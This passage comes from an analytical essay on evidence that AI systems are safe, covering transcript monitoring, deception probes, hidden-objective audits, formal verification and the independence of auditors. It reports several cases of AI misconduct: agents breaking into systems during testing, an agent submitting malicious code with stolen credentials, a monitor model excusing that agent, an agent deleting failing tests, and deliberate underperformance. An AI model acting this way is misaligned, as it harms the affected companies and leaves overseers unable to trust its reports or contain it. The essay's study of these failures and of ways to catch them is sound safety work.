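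Monitoring can also be slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four break-ins. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and no other case as serious was found. Finding a break-in about seven months late can help improve the next model, but it can't prevent damage such as the loss of a database.

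To prevent harm, a monitor has to block an action before it takes effect. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had an incident of its own while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, is adding this kind of monitoring to its cyber tests and tightening control of internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

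People cannot read millions of transcripts, so the monitor will usually be another AI model, which may be too lenient. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents had approved it.

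A monitor is at least easier to test than a claim that a model has no hidden objective. Testers can insert known misconduct into ordinary work and measure how much of it the monitor catches, just as the hospital's vendor planted faults to test its human engineers. Planted misconduct, like the vendor's planted faults, may be easier to spot than real misconduct. The July transcripts would be a good source of real examples.

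## Can looking inside a model, or mathematical proof, supply the missing evidence?

The monitoring that caught agents misbehaving in 2026 relied on what the agents wrote and did, and that record may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

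Two other kinds of evidence don't depend on a model's outward behaviour. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might reveal a goal that isn't apparent from how the model behaves. Formal verification, a mathematical proof checked by computer, might show that an agent can't do certain kinds of damage, whatever its goals.

### How a probe could warn of deception

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in layer after layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold t:

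w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ > t

Researchers build a deception probe by collecting answers they know to be honest and answers they know to be deceptive, then using a computer to find the weights that best separate the two. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. At the hospital, a probe could check the agent's activations while the agent describes a change to the prescribing software, and alert an engineer if the activations resemble those of a lying model.

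The best result that Seth and Sankarapu cite comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on simple examples such as the model following instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes in more realistic situations, in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, which is the chance that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

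Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered their probes too weak to be a robust defence. The 1% false-alarm rate comes from chats that had nothing to do with deception, so a probe might raise more false alarms on an honest agent that investigates fraud.

### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose a company's model gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is deceptive. The probe catches nearly all of the 100 deceptive answers. It also flags 1% of the honest ones, producing about 100,000 false alarms a day, or 1,000 for each deceptive answer it catches. If checking each alarm takes five minutes, the company needs about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

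For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A stricter threshold lowers the rate but also misses more deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification, such as making up a result, on records of Google's Gemini working as an agent. Its AUROC was an excellent 0.979, but it caught 57% of the deceptive runs with false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, and only 19% with false alarms on 1%. The probe read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records, so a probe on Gemini itself might do better.

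A second check would help. If another AI model checked every alarm and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would see ten false alarms for each real one. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and both might wrongly flag an honest discussion of fraud.

The problem is also much smaller at the hospital. The agent makes 1,000 changes a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about ten false alarms. The proportion of false alarms is as bad as before, but an engineer could spend an afternoon checking each one. Probes are therefore more promising for guarding a small number of dangerous actions than for screening everything a popular model writes.

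### What did the probe learn?

A probe can also get a perfect score for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a small model's true and false answers about history. The probe then separated true from false answers about geography and science without error. But every prompt for a lie invited the model to play a fiction game, while every prompt for an honest answer was a short question. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the game rather than a general sign of lying.

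*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on models playing characters who contradict the facts. Its subtitle names the problems as "role-play failures and spurious correlations". The paper also points out that some probes presented as deception detectors are effectively trained to detect lies. An agent can deceive without lying, as the maintenance agent would if it truthfully reported that its new code passed every test but didn't mention that it had deleted the tests that failed.

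Developers could accidentally make this worse. If a company keeps retraining a model until the probe stops flagging deception, it might get an honest model, or one that deceives in ways the probe can't detect.

### Searching for a planted objective

A probe tests for something researchers have defined in advance, but an auditor may not know what to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an unknown goal. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward, including things rewarded by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams that knew nothing about this goal then investigated the model, and three found it.

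The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the other three could examine its internals and training data. Seth and Sankarapu treat the result as a success for interpretability, but those teams also used behavioural tests and searched the training data, so nobody can tell how much examining the internals helped.

Games like this are still useful because they can measure how often auditors miss a hidden objective. Suppose that, over many games, auditors missed one planted objective in four. A reviewer who put the chance of a hidden objective at 10% before a clean audit would then put it at about 3% afterward, by the earlier formula. But four teams examining one model are far too few to establish such a rate, and objectives that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

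Auditing a model is easier with an earlier version to compare it with. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied open models that researchers had given hidden behaviours through extra training. Comparing each model's internal units before and after that training helped an auditor find the behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone might be able to recover it. A regulator would want to know this before accepting a claim that a model lacks such knowledge.

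### Are individual neurons readable?

These internal units, called neurons, each respond to certain patterns in the text by adding a fixed contribution to the model's activations. For years, most researchers believed that models packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. In an early image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

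*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate. A judge given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons mix concepts.

Research from outside Goodfire supports this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for an Anthropic research programme, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helps a model produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron looks confusing when only its triggers are studied, but it contributes the same thing in both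 cases. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as the artificial units many had been using instead.

Others are less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones use more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

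Even if Cammarata is right, readable neurons would not show that a model has no hidden objective. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the 2% to 4% that nobody understands would still include tens of thousands. An objective could also be hidden among the neurons people do understand. If training had taught the hospital's agent to close repair requests at patients' expense, that goal might involve thousands of neurons that each do something harmless, such as recognising a deadline, and understanding each one separately would not reveal the goal.

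The big companies' interpretability teams have also adopted more modest goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to explain models completely to catching misbehaviour and investigating its causes.

### What a safety proof consists of

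Formal verification can avoid the need to understand the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety, which needs three parts.

| Part | What it does | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The agent never destroys the last good backup |
| World model | Describes how actions change the world | How the backup server responds to every command, including when a disk fails |
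| Verifier | Shows that the specification holds in the world model | A proof covering every possible sequence of commands |

A proof covers every case the world model allows, including ones no tester would think of. The vendor would not need 300,000 repairs to support its claim, and it wouldn't matter whether the agent could recognise a test. Where certainty is impossible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a proven limit on the probability of failure. They want society to choose that limit through collective deliberation, which fits the idea that a parliament should decide how much risk to tolerate.

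### Harm is hard to define

A mathematical specification is manageable for "the last good backup" but not for "the agent never harms a patient." Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

A developer could specify something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system that tries to keep complaints low may do so in a way that helps no one, such as making the complaint form hard to find. Loose specifications therefore become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

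Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety have to define what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs. They also expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. These are good reasons to keep working on specifications, but a reviewer today would still have to ask which harms a proof leaves out.

### The world model is incomplete

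A proof about the hospital would need a model of nurses, patients and software from a dozen suppliers. If the model leaves out the nurse who copies doses from yesterday's screen, the proof doesn't cover the harm that follows. A model that predicts well on average isn't enough either. Yu (2026) explains in *Towards Safe World Models* that mistakes in an agent's observations, memory or actions can also lead to unsafe decisions.

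Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only about 14% for 20,000 steps, the number the hospital's agent would take in a year if each change needed 20. They also suggest allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting it. For instance, a proof could assume that the engineers approve every change, however bad.

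An AI system's ability to carry out complicated, dangerous plans doesn't fully establish that world models can be accurate enough for a safety proof. Proponents of such proofs argue that it does, because the system must itself be able to predict the world well. But the system needs to predict only the consequences of a plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover every plan the system might try. People might also be unable to read the system's own model of the world.

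### Does Rice's theorem rule out safety proofs?

Some critics of proofs cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as ever deleting a backup.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a backup. Take any program that never touches the backups and add a final line that deletes one. The new program deletes a backup if and only if the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

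But a regulator needs evidence only about the program in front of her, and its developer can design it to be easy to check. For example, a program with no way to send commands to the backup server obviously can't delete a backup. The checker can also return "not proved", in which case the regulator refuses approval. She would then reject some safe programs, as can happen under any rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

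For language models, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle to proof than Rice's theorem. A model of fixed size that reads prompts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 pieces. Researchers would need a proof that covers all the prompts without checking each one, and they would first have to write down the property to prove.

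### Proofs became cheap in 2026

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. They expected AI to automate much of that work, and it has quickly done so. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to write a 43-million-line proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages. The new one is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

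Ordinary software has benefited too. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. A regulator's staff could not read that many lines, but a computer can check the proofs, which leaves people to check what has been proved.

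It can be hard to tell whether a theorem written in Lean says what it is meant to say. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that, for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI published with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

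Programs have the same problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for a standard set of coding tasks, using an existing method. The proof checker accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs included no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had mostly confirmed that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined specification.

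The researchers' own stricter system required that tie for every program, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a number that isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program can return 0 and still be "verified". Testing is still useful after a proof because it can reveal that the specification was wrong.

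Specifications also need maintenance. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large collections of AI-written proofs that used different versions of Lean and defined some of the same objects differently. Every update can change what a definition means without causing an error, so trusted experts have to keep reviewing the definitions. Guu concludes that these maintainers, not the systems that write proofs, are now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make much the same argument about software in *The proof is in the spec*. Their company sells verification services, but the mathematicians' experience supports their argument.

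### Proving things about the software around an agent

Some useful properties are easy to specify. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. Lorica had earlier written about a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. Requiring a proof that the database returns whatever users put into it would have ruled out that change.

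Dalrymple and colleagues list other early candidates, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, machines that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. None of these requires a definition of harm or a model of human society.

The maintenance agent's vendor could make a small program, called a gateway, the agent's only route to the company's servers. The vendor could then prove that the gateway never passes on a command to delete a backup, whatever the agent sends. The proof would hold even if the agent had a hidden objective. Changing the model makes most other evidence out of date, but this proof would still hold because the gateway stays the same.

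The guarantee would be narrow. Someone has to list every command that can destroy a backup, including commands that overwrite it or set it to expire tomorrow. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, but attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in it. There must also be no routes around the gateway like those OpenAI's agents found before they attacked Hugging Face. Even then, the proof wouldn't stop the agent from slowly corrupting records that the backups then copy.

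### What could go in a regulator's file today

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers submit three kinds of internal evidence about a specific claim, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. The first is a probe that recognises the relevant requests, the second is an experiment that switches off parts of the model to see whether it stops refusing, and the third is a comparison of the model before and after its safety training. Because a developer could train a model to look good on any one measure, agreement among the three would be more convincing than a single result. They think the simpler parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but not yet for the largest models.

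One proposal would require the probe to have an AUROC of at least 0.95. The *AgentDecept* probe would pass with 0.979, even though it misses four-fifths of the deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A regulator should instead ask how much deception the probe catches when tested on kinds that were not in its training examples, at a false-alarm rate low enough for the company to investigate the alarms.

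An audit report could list which planted objectives the same auditors had found and missed in earlier games. After an incident, internal evidence could also help explain what a model believed when it acted, a question Lindsey's team now works on. A regulator could then learn whether an agent broke into a real company because it thought it was in a simulation. That would call for a different remedy than if the agent knew the company was real.

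For a proof, the file should contain the specification in plain language, the assumptions about hardware and access, and everything needed to run the check again. Rerunning it may require a powerful computer. The Xena post reports that a check of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and succeeded only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. A gateway's proof should be far smaller. The regulator's engineers could spend most of their time checking whether the vendor's list of forbidden commands omits any way to destroy a backup.

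## Who should check developers' claims, and what must they be allowed to see?

A regulator's engineers could check the gateway's proof themselves, because the vendor can give them the whole program. But most of the evidence about a frontier model stays inside the company that trained it, so outsiders have to examine it there, and how much they learn depends largely on what the company lets them see.

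### What each kind of access can test

| Access | What the checker can do | A claim this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send the model requests and read its answers | "The product refuses to help make a biological weapon" |
| Documents | Read safety cases, test results and incident reports | "We ran every test our safety framework promises" |
| Partial internals | See the model's word probabilities and unedited reasoning, and switch off its safeguards | "This dangerous answer has a probability below one in a million" |
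| Full weights and activations | Run probes, retrain the model and disable parts of it | "The model is not hiding any hacking skills" |
| Company records and staff | Inspect computing records and decisions, and interview employees | "We are not using a stronger model internally" |

Testers who can only send queries can easily refute a safety claim, since one usable recipe for a pathogen is enough, but they have trouble confirming such a claim. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, only the team limited to queries failed. Importance sampling requires access to the model's word probabilities, and the extra training that restored the abilities of deliberately underperforming models requires permission to retrain them.

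An auditor with full access to a model's weights still can't test some claims. The weights don't show whether the company uses a stronger model internally, and they wouldn't have revealed that OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alarm. Somebody has to read messages and talk to people to find that out.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly assesses what she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. She might approve the public product and never see an internal tool with much broader permissions. Her findings might be out of date a week later because the company has relaxed a filter. Or the company might protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues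 therefore want auditors to examine the whole company: its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust. Each level includes the access given at the previous one.

| Level | Duration | What it adds | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
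|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outsiders run their own tests on several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and read some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled testers can bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Auditors repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff, and confirm that customers get the model they tested | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
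| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, and tamper-evident records of what the hardware has run | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

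A level 1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, she could add that she had reproduced the company's own results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Level 3 would let her rule out large undisclosed training runs. Level 4 is meant for situations in which the parties don't trust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

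Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI because it is already possible and much better than a company assessing itself. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year had a system within three months of the best available. Audits that give more confidence cost more, and are more worthwhile where mistakes would be worse or companies have strong reasons to cut corners. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now.

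Companies that need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act can easily afford level 2. The smallest of them has had $5 billion in revenue over three years, and $1 million is 0.02% of that. A more serious limitation is that auditors at both recommended levels assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is tolerable as a starting point, because the known failures of 2026 look more like missed warnings than fraud. But lawmakers should not conclude from a favourable level 2 audit that the company has nothing to hide. Several contributors to the paper also work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably do some of the auditing.

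### Who does the checking now

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Four of those companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the danger from agents that developers use internally. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in tests for scheming. SecureBio, another non-profit, works on biological threats. These groups have much of the available expertise, but they work inside a company only when it invites them.

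The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models for their governments, mostly under voluntary agreements. They can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators cannot get but may need to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. In 2025 the US center also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers because it can demand access to a model.

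Commercial firms have also started to act as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic for its income, but it has a reason to want Claude to sell. American rules would not let an accounting firm with such close business ties to Anthropic audit its accounts.

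### Licensing the checkers

In 2025, before Congress took up the idea, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill to license private checkers. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection would have given developers a good reason to get certified, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

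The FRONTIER Act would make the check compulsory for the largest developers. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation applying for an IVO licence would submit details of its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, report its sources of funding, and review its leaders and employees for conflicts of interest. Expert panels could advise the Commerce Department on which applicants to license.

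The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan proved misleading, or if the IVO strayed from the plan badly enough to impair its work, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or neglected its other legal duties. SB 813 had several similar grounds. Under the federal bill, an IVO whose verified models fell short of the benefit-against-risk standard could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer was to blame for not making them.

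This exception rewards an IVO for reporting every weakness it finds, but it could also produce long reports full of minor recommendations, written mainly to protect the IVO. The department would have to redo some of the IVOs' assessments to find out which IVOs were careless, because it could not judge them by waiting for disasters. If a lenient IVO approved a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 90% chance of ten years passing without one.

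### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's fees may lose the client by being strict. Credit ratings offer an unusually clean test of whether such dependence makes assessors more lenient. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose to about the same level.

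The best experiment on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

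Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but regulators have tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating an inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2023, its inspectors still found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately pick risky ones. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor only at level 3, so developers could still pay under their near-term goal.

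Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses and hires a licensed IVO. Trahan's revision would have the government assign evaluators instead. The Gujarat results suggest this is a substantial improvement, because an evaluator no longer has to please a company to get its business. Assignment would work best with fixed fees and repeat checks, as in the experiment. The main argument against assignment is that a company knows which evaluators are competent, while the government could assign people who don't understand the company's systems. A government could reduce that problem by drawing from a short list of qualified specialists, if there are enough of them.

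### Too few people

California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). They will need the same few evaluators. One evaluator, METR, assesses companies, works with the British institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

METR's autumn investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. An IVO that had to answer eight questions of that size every six months would need about ten full-time specialists for each developer, or a hundred for ten developers. A country can train a hundred people, but they would need the skills AI companies pay most for. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that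 person's work. Longer waiting periods before auditors can join companies they have audited would protect auditors' independence, but would also discourage some good people from becoming auditors.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, largely because of a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have stopped its publication, although it didn't redact anything.

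The third piece of work went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it: measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

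METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

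A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. She judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

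In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

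The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the margin of error was too wide to distinguish the two numbers, and a reader would have thought the threshold was further away than it was. METR discovered this by comparing the public and private versions of the document and doing simple arithmetic, without needing the weights or running any tests. An informed lawmaker could learn a lot if given the same right to read the private version.

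### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and work in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

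METR's conduct is a reasonable answer to the first charge. It publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. The point about authority is much harder to answer. Midway through the autumn investigation, METR was due to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion. METR takes no fee, so it doesn't risk losing income, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

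In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk team has. It gave up the right to veto what they publish and limited redactions to categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, InternetUA). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. These terms are clearly better than those of the October review, but Anthropic can end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its inspectors.

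### What Anthropic redacted

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, details of what might slow its research, and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to describe.

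Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a good reason, and not only for Anthropic, because if the redacted pages showed which research methods were working, rivals could copy them, and publishing a safety assessment would have sped up the AI race. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

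Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal. That would matter less if the evidence were clear, but METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Two careful readers of those pages could disagree about whether the true figure was 1.5 or 2.5. Outsiders also cannot repeat METR's analysis without the redacted data. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

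A regulator has to decide whether evidence this uncertain is strong enough to meet the confidence part of an assurance standard. If she sees only METR's conclusion, METR has in effect made that decision for her. Anthropic's argument for secrecy concerns rival developers, so it does not require withholding the evidence from regulators. Drug companies already show the FDA formulas and manufacturing methods that they hide from competitors. Brundage and colleagues would likewise give the full audit to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary to the public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report.

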